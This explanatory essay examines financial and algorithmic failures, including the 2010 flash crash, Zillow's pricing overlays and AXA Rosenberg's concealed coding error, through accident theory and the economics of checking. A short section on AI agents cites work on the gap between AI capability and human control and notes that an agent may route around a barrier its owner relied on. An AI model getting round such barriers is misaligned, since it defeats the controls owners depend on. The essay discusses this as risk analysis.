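At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, with American share prices already falling on bad economic news from Europe, an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, reconstructed what followed in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

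The program was set to sell 9% as many contracts as the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. Earlier that year, the same company had taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using manual trading and several programs that considered price and time.

The selling program's rule treated heavy trading as a sign of plentiful buyers. Among the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and try to hold very little. Once they had bought all they wanted, they began to sell, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. If trading rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 20,000, a program set to sell 9% of the volume raises its sales from 900 contracts a minute to 1,800, even if no new investor has arrived. In the 14 seconds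 from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

Other buyers withdrew. The value of buy orders waiting in the E-mini market fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level, and the price dropped by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard on the exchange halted trading for five seconds. According to CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, the pause gave participants time to enter, change or cancel orders, and they placed the buy orders that had been missing. The price then began to recover, although the selling program kept running for several more minutes.

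By then, traders who profit from price gaps between markets had spread the fall to ordinary shares. Many firms' trading systems paused automatically when prices moved too far, and staff had to decide whether it was safe to continue. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but together the pauses removed many of the remaining buyers. Investment funds had a related problem in August 2007, when many of them sold the same shares at once.

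The New York Stock Exchange's own safeguard slowed trading in a share whose price was moving sharply, but some other exchanges did not follow it. According to a separate analysis by CME Group, orders went to those exchanges instead, where there might be fewer buyers, and prices kept falling. More than two minutes after the futures had begun to recover, shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent. That price was a stub quote, which a dealer posts to meet a duty to offer a price, without expecting anyone to accept it. In all, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes before.

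The flash crash is better evidence for Perrow's view than Knight's accident is, because it did not require any program to malfunction. The slowdown in New York is also a clear case of a safeguard creating a new interaction. But the selling program had no minimum price, which is an ordinary control, and a five-second hard limit ended the fall in futures. The exchange could impose that limit because it saw every order in its market, while none of the trading firms could have imposed it.

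### Disputes over the cause, and the new trading halts

CME Group told the SEC that its markets had functioned properly that day. It had an interest in that conclusion, but its trading records do raise a difficulty for the official account. The 75,000 contracts in the selling program were less than 5% of the about 1.6 million E-mini contracts traded between 2 and 3 p.m. In *Crash Cart*, a CFTC commissioner's statement, Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". He described the sale as a shock to a market that was already nervous and short of buyers.

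In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with manipulating the E-mini market on several days, including the day of the 2010 crash. He had used software to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel, which made supply look larger than it was. He pleaded guilty the next year. His plea establishes that he manipulated the market, but not how much this contributed to the crash, and he had switched the software off minutes before the steepest fall. If his fake orders and a crude selling program both contributed, and neither would have been enough to cause the crash on a calmer day, the case looks more like one of Perrow's accidents than it did in 2010.

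The violent swings in American government bond prices on 15 October 2014, a later episode, had even less of an explanation. Five public bodies studied the trading together and found no "clear, single cause", according to *Regulators Fail to Identify Cause of Abnormal US Treasury Trading* (2015), a note by the law firm Proskauer. Perrow's theory would predict this, but investigators can also miss a cause that exists.

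Regulators responded to the flash crash mainly with market-wide trading halts. From June 2010, American exchanges paused trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price had moved 10% within five minutes. The regulators also banned stub quotes, as CME Group had recommended. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that an advisory committee made 14 proposals in February 2011, including an extension of the temporary measures. In April 2013 a permanent system called limit up-limit down began to replace the pauses. It blocks trades outside a band around a share's recent average price, and if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

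These halts loosen the coupling whatever the cause, and they apply on every exchange, so orders cannot move to a venue that is still trading. The CFTC's *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013) gave the general reason for such changes, which was that older safeguards had relied on human judgment and human speed.

The halts have had side effects. On 24 August 2015, after share prices fell sharply overseas, there were 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds, according to the SEC's staff. Many were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of other shares. With trading in some of those shares delayed or halted, dealers could not easily work out what a fund was worth, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held. The new rules had limited the disorder in most large shares, whose prices stayed far closer to normal than in 2010,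 but had added to the disorder in funds.

### Sagan's comparison with high-reliability theory

Perrow's main opponents were the researchers who studied aircraft carriers and other organizations that rarely fail. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, set the two schools side by side in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on the site Understanding Society, presents the comparison along with the reliability school's main recommendations. In outline, the schools disagree as follows:

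| | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Serious accidents | Good design and management can prevent them | Inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems |
| Safety as a goal | Leaders put it first | It competes with other goals |
| Backups | Make the whole safer than its parts | Add complexity and encourage risk-taking |
| Authority | Belongs with those nearest the danger | Must be both local and central |
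| Learning | Comes from accidents, near misses and simulation | Suffers from blame and poor reporting |

Sagan tested the theories on the safety record of American nuclear weapons and found a long series of close calls in the archives. The case had seemed to favor the reliability school, because the armed forces had spent heavily on safety and no weapon had ever detonated by accident. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned that alarm into the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them.

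Sagan concluded that normal accident theory explained this record better. The alarm interacted with the wiring in a way nobody had planned, which fits the theory, but a person improvised a remedy in time, and none of the close calls became a nuclear accident. Sagan's strongest point may be that the organizations often explained away their near misses instead of learning from them.

Other safety researchers have tried to avoid choosing between the two. In *Learning from Incidents*, Cooke (2003) proposes bridging them with a system for learning from small incidents, because many disasters follow warnings that the organization ignored. Knight's loss of October 2011 was such a warning. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that the reliability school's conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Perrow's remarks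 on air traffic control, one of that school's favorite cases, suggest a reason. If controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time for correction, we can learn little from their good record about systems without that slack.

### Can evidence count against the theory?

The most common objection to Perrow's theory is that it is very hard to refute. He gives no way to measure complexity or coupling, and placed the systems on his chart by judgment. An analyst who already knows about an accident can nearly always find an interaction that nobody expected and call the system complex. The theory's success has made this problem worse. A 2000 review of *Normal Accidents* in MIT Technology Review noted that investigators now look for unexpected interactions and often find them. Long periods of safety do not count against the theory either, since Perrow does not say how often accidents should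 happen.

The Year 2000 problem offered a rare chance to test the theory in advance. Many old programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Perrow discussed the danger in the new edition, and his publisher says he considered it the "quintessential" normal accident of the time. The date passed with only scattered, minor failures. Defenders of the theory can point to the years programmers spent repairing the code, but if those repairs were enough, then controls prevented the accident, as the rival explanation would predict. If the repairs were largely unnecessary, the systems were less tightly coupled than Perrow feared.

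The missing-controls view has a similar weakness. A fairer test would classify firms before anything goes wrong, by the number of links between their systems and the time between one step and the next. Perrow's view leads to two predictions that could turn out to be false. The first is that among firms with equally good controls, those with more links and less time between steps will suffer more large losses. The second is that slowing a system down will reduce losses even if the firm improves nothing else.

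### AI agents as complex systems

Writers on AI risk have taken up Perrow's argument. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues cited it in an overview of catastrophic AI risks, arguing that organizations cannot avoid all accidents and should therefore concentrate on keeping them from cascading. This use of the theory argues by analogy that AI systems will have accidents because other complex systems do, and a firm cannot use it to work out which of its agents to worry about.

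Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, study disasters far larger than a firm's insolvency, but their method is more exact. They separate the first failure, its spread, the failure of a barrier and the loss of any means of recovery, and ask for evidence on each. They also describe how failures may become correlated when institutions depend on the same models or decision pipelines, which is close to Hagen's common-mode failure. Suppose each of ten firms has a 1% chance of a serious agent error on a given day. If the errors are independent, all ten firms will fail together about once in 10²⁰ days. If every error comes from a flaw in a model they share, this will happen about once in 100 days. Researchers can measure this dependence by giving the same tasks to agents from different firms and counting how often they make the same mistake.

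Sienicki and Sienicki also define a gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to control them. They acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so for now the gap has the same weakness as Perrow's chart.

Agents do not fit neatly into the chart. Tightly coupled systems have a fixed order of steps and one way to reach the goal, but an agent that finds one route closed can often try another. This flexibility should help recovery, but it also means that nobody knows the full sequence of steps beforehand and that the agent may find a way around a barrier its owner was relying on. The firm can still decide how much time to leave between a decision and its effect. If it holds payments for an hour, staff can cancel a wrong one in that time, even if they do not yet understand why the agent made it.

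## The view that managers cause the losses: house pricing and investment models

The third explanation is that managers' decisions caused the losses, even though the software was blamed. A model can estimate what a house is worth, but managers decide how many houses to buy, how much error to accept and whether to follow the estimate at all. If the business then loses a lot of money, it suits managers to blame the algorithm, because that makes the loss look like a technical fault rather than a result of their choices.

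The strongest argument for this view is that managers usually decide how many houses a firm buys, and the loss from a faulty model grows with that number. Suppose a model overvalues houses by an average of $10,000. A firm that buys 100 houses as a trial discovers the error after losing $1 million, while a firm that buys 10,000 with the same model loses $100 million. Managers also affect how long an error lasts. An engineer who finds a fault can rarely shut down a line of business, so the time it takes to stop the error often depends on how a manager responds to the engineer's report.

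Blaming managers is as prone to hindsight bias as listing missing controls. To attribute a particular loss to managers, an investigator has to show that they had a real choice and enough information at the time, and that a different choice would have made the loss much smaller.

### Normalization of deviance

Managers who tolerate a fault are not always reckless. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. She described a process she called the normalization of deviance, in which people depart from a standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure gradually becomes the new standard.

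Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was never supposed to damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They analyzed the damage and concluded that the ring still had a margin of safety, and NASA kept flying. More damage followed on later flights, and each time the engineers found a reason to accept it, so the standard moved from no erosion to some erosion and then to more. The evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold because it stiffened the rings. NASA managers challenged their data, and the company's own managers withdrew the advice.

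Vaughan argued that managers mostly followed NASA's procedures, and that the pressure to fly had shaped what everybody regarded as normal. She rejected the popular story that they had broken the rules and knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule. Her work supports the claim that disasters begin in an organization's decisions, but gives little support to the idea that replacing a few bad managers would prevent them.

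Automated decision systems can speed up this process. A program may repeat a decision thousands of times a day, so a fault that rarely does harm soon looks safe. People come to ignore warnings in the same way, as Knight Capital's staff did when they left automatic emails unread.

### How Zillow Offers grew

Zillow runs the most visited property website in the United States. Its Zestimate program estimates the current value of more than 100 million homes. In April 2018 the company began buying homes itself through a service called Zillow Offers. It paid cash, made repairs and put the homes back on the market.

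Much of the public information about how managers ran this business comes from shareholders who sued the company. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022) sets out their allegations. The judge had to assume they were true to decide whether the case could proceed, so they are not findings of fact.

At first, an owner who liked the Zestimate could ask Zillow for an offer. Zillow sent a pricing expert, who adjusted the estimate. Zillow then used other models to forecast how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime, before making its offer.

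Zillow co-founder Rich Barton returned as chief executive in February 2019. He announced a goal of $20 billion in revenue over five years and a target of buying and selling 5,000 homes a month. Zillow had entered the market after its competitors Opendoor and Offerpad, and higher volume would lower its costs. In February 2021 it began using the Zestimate as its initial offer in some markets, which removed the pricing expert from that step. The company presented this as a sign of confidence in its technology.

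According to the complaint, which relies partly on former employees, Zillow then fell behind its purchase goals because its models underestimated how fast prices were rising. It bought an average of 1,823 homes a quarter in the two quarters before it changed course. On 15 June it announced an upgrade that let the Zestimate react faster to the market.

The shareholders allege that managers had meanwhile started "Project Ketchup", a plan to catch up. Its main tool was the overlay, an adjustment that managers add to a model's output. According to the complaint, between about the start of June and August 2021, overlays raised offers in all markets by an average of 4 to 8% above the prices that the algorithm and the pricing analysts had indicated, or $12,000 to $24,000 on a $300,000 home. Purchases then averaged 7,359 homes a quarter over three quarters, four times the earlier rate.

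According to the complaint, the plan also caused problems in another department. To recover some of the extra cost, Zillow asked its contractors to renovate more homes for less money. Many turned the work down, so unrenovated homes piled up, and Zillow had to pay to hold them and risked losses if the market fell.

Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 in the third quarter of 2021. On 18 October Zillow said it would buy no more that year and blamed a shortage of labor and supplies for renovations. On 1 November, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), Bloomberg reported that Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion. The next day Zillow announced that it would close the business and cut a quarter of its workforce.

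Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back (Zillow Group, 2021). It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the following quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. Zillow could stop making offers at once, but it still had to complete existing contracts, so its losses continued after it decided to stop.

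Zillow had $3.2 billion in cash and investments, and its internet business, which includes advertising, earned $130 million before tax that quarter. Its home-buying division lost $422 million before tax in the same quarter, enough to destroy a company with $400 million of capital and no other business.

### Why sellers accept the wrong offers

Overlays are especially dangerous in home buying because of adverse selection, the tendency of better-informed counterparties to accept mainly the offers that are mistakes in their favor. A homeowner knows about problems that the buyer's model may not include, such as a damp basement or a noisy neighbor, and can compare an offer with the price an agent suggests.

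Suppose every house is worth $300,000. Half of the model's offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low. Every owner knows the true value and refuses anything below it. The firm then buys only the houses it has overvalued and overpays by $20,000 each time, even though the model is unbiased.

Now managers add an overlay to every offer:

| Overlay | High offer | Low offer | Houses bought per 100 offers | Average overpayment | Total overpayment |
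|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $320,000 | $280,000 | 50 | $20,000 | $1.00 million |
| 6% | $339,200 | $296,800 | 50 | $39,200 | $1.96 million |
| 8% | $345,600 | $302,400 | 100 | $24,000 | $2.40 million |

The 6% overlay nearly doubles the loss without adding any purchases, because the low offers are still too low. At 8%, the low offers exceed $300,000 and every owner accepts. Purchases double and the average overpayment is lower than at 6%, so a manager who follows only those two figures would see an improvement even though the total loss has grown.

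Errors in practice vary more smoothly. If they follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and managers add m dollars to each offer, the average overpayment on the houses the firm buys is

m + σ · φ(m/σ) / Φ(m/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at that point and Φ is the area to its left, which is also the share of owners who accept. With σ at $20,000 and no overlay, half the owners accept and the firm overpays by about $16,000 per house. An overlay of $18,000, which is 6% of the value, raises acceptance to 82% and the average overpayment to about $24,500. The loss per 100 offers rises from $0.8 million to $2 million.

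Both versions exaggerate the problem, because many owners will accept less than full value for a quick and certain sale, which is how such companies expect to make money. But the examples show that a buyer who knows less than the seller should bid below its own estimate, whereas an overlay raises the bid. The buyer should also measure its model's errors on the homes it actually buys, because a test on all the homes in a city will miss the problem. Sending an expert to look at the house helps too, by reducing the seller's advantage, so removing that step mattered more than it may have seemed to.

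### Unpredictable prices or a deliberate bet?

Barton gave a different explanation in Zillow's announcement, saying that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated." According to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, the company added that the business could be consistently profitable only at a large scale, which would require too much capital, make earnings too volatile and bring a much lower return than it had imagined.

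This explanation has some merit. Zillow had to predict prices months ahead during a pandemic, when past prices were a poor guide. A model that lags behind the market can also make a firm's purchases swing sharply, even if managers do nothing to cause it. While prices climb, its offers are too low and few owners accept. When the climb slows, the same lag makes its offers too high, and many owners accept.

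Zillow also had a business reason to raise its offers. Jeremy Wacksman, its chief operating officer, told an investment conference in September 2021 that the company wanted to stay within 2% of break-even on each home. It had made 5.76% in the second quarter, so by that standard it had been paying too little. Offers about 4% higher would have reduced the margin to roughly 1.8%, and offers 8% higher would have turned it into a loss of about 2.2%.

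But Wacksman also said that "a good chunk" of the profit came from rising house prices. A higher offer would bring the margin back to the target only if prices kept rising as they had in the spring. The managers knew how much their profit depended on the market, so when they added a large overlay, they were betting that the rise would last.

Zillow's lawyers argued that adjusting the pricing models was no different from applying overlays. A 5% overlay and a recalibration that adds 5% do produce the same offer, but engineers who recalibrate a model have to fit it to sales, whereas managers can choose an overlay to reach a purchase target. The shareholders say that Zillow chose its overlays this way. Zillow pointed to its statement at the time that it was testing how sellers responded to price in a hot market.

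The size of the loss is consistent with the shareholders' account. The write-down works out to about $31,400 for each of the 9,680 homes bought in the third quarter. The 7,000 homes that Zillow was offering to investors had an average price of about $400,000, so the write-down was close to 8% of the price, near the top of the alleged range of overlays. The comparison is crude because some of the write-down must reflect changes in the market and the two groups of homes only partly overlap.

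Opendoor's results are a better test because it was buying homes with its own pricing models in the same months. It bought about 15,000 in the third quarter of 2021 and reported a gross profit of around $200 million. If unpredictable prices fully explained Zillow's loss, Opendoor should have been in similar trouble then. Opendoor did lose $928 million in a single quarter a year later, after mortgage rates had risen sharply. Zillow's own choices therefore seem to explain much of its loss in 2021, while Barton's explanation better explains why it closed the business instead of repairing it.

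### What the courts decided

The shareholders sued Zillow for misleading investors, rather than for pricing homes badly. They claimed that between 5 August and 2 November 2021 its executives had credited better models and strong customer demand for growth that came from overlays. They filed the case two weeks after the share price fell by 32% over two days in November.

In December 2022 the judge refused to dismiss most of the claims. Zillow had acknowledged that it did not rely solely on algorithms to price homes, and it referred to its "gross price overlays" in its own argument, so the dispute was mainly about the overlays' size and purpose rather than their existence. In August 2024 the judge allowed the shareholders to sue as a group, in an order that describes the alleged overlays as reaching 7%, not 4 to 8%. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld that order in *Jaeger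 v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2025). The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026) shows that on 5 October 2026 the justices declined to hear a further appeal.

Three weeks later Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million, of which insurance would cover about $48 million. Stempel (2026) reports in *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action* that Zillow did not admit wrongdoing and that the settlement needs a judge's approval. The shareholders' lawyers, Hagens Berman (2026), said they would first ask the court for preliminary approval. If the court approves the settlement, no jury will decide whether Project Ketchup worked as the complaint describes.

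### AXA Rosenberg's hidden coding error

The evidence on managers' conduct is stronger for AXA Rosenberg, an investment manager in California whose model chose shares with little human involvement. The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) describes a coding error that a senior official knew about and told others to hide. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

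The model had three parts. One rated companies by their earnings and valuation. A second estimated risks, including "common factor" risks that affect many shares at once, such as a fall in the whole oil industry. The third, an optimizer, weighed the ratings against the risks and recommended a portfolio.

In April 2007 the firm introduced a new version of the risk model, and two programmers wrote the code that linked it to the optimizer. The model reported some risks as percentages and others as decimals. The optimizer was supposed to convert the decimals but did not, so a risk of 5% reported as 0.05 would count as only 0.05%. As a result, the optimizer barely took common factor risks into account, and clients' portfolios could become too concentrated in particular industries. No one independent of the programmers checked their work, and the firm's simulations did not reveal the error.

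An employee discovered the error in June 2009 while testing the next version, and proposed fixing it immediately. Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and chairman, refused. He owned or controlled 21% of the firm and had written the original model. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011), he said the correction should wait for the new risk model and told the staff who knew about the error to keep quiet. When the employee asked whether to tell the chief investment officer, Rosenberg said no.

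Clients were already complaining about poor returns and too much exposure to certain industries, and the firm blamed market volatility. A team in London had begun its own investigation and was close to finding the error by August. In early September some of Rosenberg's staff admitted the error to the team. Later that month a committee approved the change that corrected it in American portfolios, although some members did not know there was an error. In October a director asked about the model's performance, and Rosenberg answered that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes.

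The firm corrected the remaining portfolios by early November. Later that month an employee told the chief executive. The firm informed the SEC on 31 March 2010, the day its examiners arrived at the office, and clients on 15 April.

The error affected 608 of 1,421 client portfolios and cost them $216.8 million. According to the SEC, the firm agreed to repay $217 million and pay a $25 million penalty, and Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry. Stempel (2011) reported in *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* that the firm also settled a separate lawsuit, led by four pension funds, for $65 million.

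The error ran for about 26 months before anyone found it, and for another three to four months or more after that. If clients had lost money at a steady rate, only 10 to 15% of their loss would have come after the discovery, when Rosenberg could have disclosed the error. The losses were probably not that even, and the SEC gives no breakdown, but independent checking in 2007 could have prevented far more of the loss than disclosing the error in 2009.

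The clients' losses came to about 0.3% of the roughly $70 billion the firm managed at the end of 2009, but by June 2011 it managed only $29 billion, nearly 60% less. Stempel attributes the fall partly to clients leaving because of the error. The firm might also have lost some clients if it had apologized promptly, but it would not have had to explain ten months of silence to them.

This was not normalization of deviance, because everyone involved could see that the error was a serious departure from the rules. The employee who found it wanted to correct it, and the firm's policy required staff to report to senior management any breakdown in risk controls that caused a loss of $25,000. The chairman told those involved to hide the error.

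### Two Sigma's open models

In a later case, a known weakness did no obvious harm for years. Two Sigma, an investment firm in New York, also uses computer models to decide what to buy and sell. By March 2019, employees had recognized that weak access controls left some of these models open to unauthorized changes, but the firm did not deal with the problem until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee altered more than a dozen models without authorization, and the firm made investments for clients that it would not otherwise have made.

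Two Sigma voluntarily repaid $165 million to the harmed funds and accounts and agreed to $90 million in civil penalties, according to the SEC (2025). The agency also charged it with breaking a rule that protects whistleblowers. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings. It told InvestmentNews that it had reported the issue itself in 2023 and compensated clients promptly (*NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M*).

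Two Sigma fits Vaughan's description better than AXA Rosenberg does. Each month without an incident made the weakness look less urgent, although the danger had not changed. The case also fits the missing-controls view, because the fix was ordinary. Software companies routinely restrict who can change a program that is in use. But that view does not explain why the control stayed missing for the four years in which people knew about it.

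### Model risk guidance for American banks

US bank regulators have tried to help banks guard against bad models and the misuse of good ones. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance usually called by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with a shorter set of principles, SR 26-2, in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

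Under the new guidance, a bank first considers how much could go wrong with a model by looking at its complexity, assumptions and data, how much money depends on its output, and what it is for. The more important the model, the more closely the bank should examine it. The bank validates the model, normally before first use, to test whether it performs as expected and to find its limits. It then compares the output with real outcomes and watches for market changes that could make the model unreliable.

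Two passages in the guidance apply directly to managers. One warns that even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk "if it is misapplied or misused." The other recommends "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people who have the expertise to understand a model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing in the organization to get it changed.

The AXA Rosenberg case shows why all of these qualities matter. The employee who found the error had the expertise but could not overrule the chairman, while the board had the authority to act but lacked the information. Only Rosenberg and a small group of trusted staff had full access to the code, so hardly anyone independent could have examined it.

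The guidance allows overlays as one possible response to a model that no longer performs as expected. If Zillow had been subject to the guidance's principles, someone outside the purchasing team would have had to ask what evidence supported raising offers by several percent, and then compare resale prices with the higher offers. The guidance did not cover Zillow because it was not a bank. It also did not cover AXA Rosenberg or Two Sigma.

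For the banks it does cover, the 2026 version is explicitly not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes software that follows fixed rules without statistical or economic theory behind it, which would leave out a basic repricer and probably Knight's router. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". They plan to ask for public comment on how banks use such systems. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the earlier framework, so many may keep their existing procedures.

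The 2011 guidance did not stop one of the largest banks from misusing a model. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay. The next year, the bank reported from its own investigation that it had approved a new risk model in January 2012 after an inadequate review. A spreadsheet used with the model divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the risk look smaller. The bank had a group to review models, but the traders' division was in a hurry to get this one approved. We can't infer from one failure how many others the guidance prevented, but this one shows that a bank can have a model review group and still not get effective challenge.

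### Should a sound system withstand poor managers?

Those who blame missing controls can reasonably reply that ambitious targets, wishful thinking and embarrassment are as predictable as software bugs, so a firm should design its controls to handle them. On this view, the design is at fault if one executive can ruin a business by changing a number.

The reply is convincing for Two Sigma, where restricting access would have protected the models from a rogue employee however relaxed the managers were. It also holds for much of AXA Rosenberg's loss. Even at Zillow, a simple limit could have helped. If software had blocked new offers whenever purchases in a quarter reached one and a half times sales, Zillow would have bought about 4,500 homes in the third quarter instead of 9,680. At the same write-down per home, that would have cut the total write-down from $304 million to about $143 million,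 whatever the managers believed about house prices.

But a manager would have had to accept that limit, and could have lifted it. A growing business has to buy more than it sells for a while, so an executive who wants to buy 5,000 homes a month would see the limit as an obstacle. Zillow already had its 2% margin as a guide, and AXA Rosenberg had its $25,000 reporting rule, but neither prevented the loss. In the public sector, Australian officials also kept the Robodebt welfare-debt scheme running despite legal advice against its method.

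A hard limit stops a program, but managers can override it unless someone else controls it. That could be a board committee with its own access to the figures, a lender whose loan terms cap the stock of unsold homes, or a regulator. Outsiders know less about the business and will sometimes block a good decision, which slows the firm's growth. Growth would slow less if they controlled only a few limits, such as the total amount at risk and the size of any overlay, and left individual prices to the managers.

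## The view that firms choose too little checking because it costs more than acting

The fourth explanation is that firms check too little because checking costs them more than it saves. A firm compares the verification cost, the cost of finding out whether a decision was right, with the losses it expects to bear itself. It may ignore losses that fall on customers, suppliers and lenders. Weak oversight can then be rational for the firm and still do harm. This would explain why competent managers tolerate the absence of ordinary safeguards for years.

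### A check that pays for society but not for the firm

Suppose a check costs $2 and one decision in 1,000 is wrong. Each error costs the firm $1,000 and outsiders $4,000. The average costs per decision are:

| | Firm | Outsiders | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every decision | $2 | $0 | $2 |
| Check none | $1 | $4 | $5 |

By not checking, the firm saves $1 per decision while society loses $3. Over a million decisions, the firm saves $1 million and society loses $3 million.

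The example assumes that a check catches every error. If it catches a share q of errors, checking every decision benefits society only when q × $5 is more than $2, so q must be above 40%. Human reviewers have limited attention and may not always catch that many.

Firms can also choose which decisions to check. Suppose a cheap screening rule flags 10% of decisions, and these contain 80% of the errors. If eight in 1,000 flagged decisions are wrong, a $2 check saves the firm $8 on average. Among the rest, about one in 4,500 is wrong, and a check would prevent only $1.11 of harm on average, even counting outsiders' losses. Neither the firm nor society gains from checking those, so a good screening rule removes the conflict between their interests.

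Random sampling does not help the firm with isolated errors, because each check still costs $2 and saves it $1, but it works very well against a run of identical errors. The retailer whose program underpriced every order by $15 for a whole weekend could have checked one order in 100 for $40 an hour. It would have found the fault after about 100 orders and lost $1,500 instead of $1.8 million. Sampling every weekend would cost about $125,000 a year, which is worthwhile if such a fault would happen more than once in 14 years.

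A hard limit costs almost nothing per decision once someone has built it. The cost of checking therefore explains little about Knight Capital's failure, because the firm had already chosen a position limit and only needed to connect it. Knight and Zillow also lost mainly their own money, so they had a strong reason to prevent the loss.

AXA Rosenberg fits this explanation better, because its clients bore the $217 million loss from its coding error. If the firm charged, say, 0.5% of assets a year, that loss would have cut its fees by only about $1 million a year. The firm had far less at stake than its clients, which could explain why nobody independent checked the code. However, the SEC's findings don't show that anyone at the firm made this calculation, and a second programmer's time would probably have cost much less than $1 million.

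### Losses larger than the firm's capital

Under limited liability, a company's owners can lose their investment but usually do not have to pay the company's remaining debts. This encourages people to invest in risky businesses, but it also weakens the incentive to guard against rare, very large losses.

Suppose a firm has a 1% chance each year of a fault that causes $20 million of losses, and a safeguard costing $50,000 a year would prevent it. The expected loss is $200,000 a year, four times the price of the safeguard. The owners' own expected loss is

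probability × the smaller of the loss and the firm's capital

which gives these results:

| Firm's capital | Owners' expected loss per year | Does the safeguard pay for them? |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $20,000 | No |
| $5 million | $50,000 | Break-even |
| $10 million | $100,000 | Yes |
| $100 million | $200,000 | Yes |

So the most fragile firm has the least reason to protect itself. Larger court awards would not help, because the owners of the smallest firm lose the same $2 million whether the judgment is $20 million or $100 million. The legal economist Steven Shavell analyzed this in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem".

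Owners have more to lose than their capital. If the smallest firm also expects future profits worth $4 million, bankruptcy would cost its owners $6 million, and the safeguard becomes worth buying. Managers would lose their jobs in a bankruptcy, and lenders can insist on safeguards before they lend. Limited liability therefore matters most when a firm has little capital, poor prospects and creditors who cannot see how it runs its software.

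### Catalini, Hui and Wu's model

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends the argument to a whole economy in which AI agents do a growing share of the work. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual tasks. In the paper's model, every task has a cost to automate and a cost to verify.

The cost to automate falls as computing power and stored knowledge grow. In the simplest version it is i/K, where i is the task's difficulty, from 0 to 1, and K is the scale of computing. The cost to verify is

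wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ checker's experience

The time it takes to discover a mistake varies enormously. A compiler, which turns a program into a form that a computer can run, reports some errors within milliseconds, while it may take years to learn that an investment was bad. Experience makes checking easier because an expert can often recognize a bad result before it does any damage.

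A firm automates a task when an agent costs less than a worker's wage. It can afford to check the result when verification costs less than its budget for checking that task. These two conditions produce four zones:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

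The danger is in the runaway risk zone, where firms may use agents without checking them. Catalini and colleagues define a "measurability gap", which is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. Suppose people can afford to check 60% of tasks, spread evenly across all levels of difficulty:

| | Agents can do | People can check | Automated and checkable | Automated but not checkable | Gap |
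|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 60% | 24% | 16% | −20 points |
| Computing doubles | 80% | 60% | 48% | 32% | +20 points |
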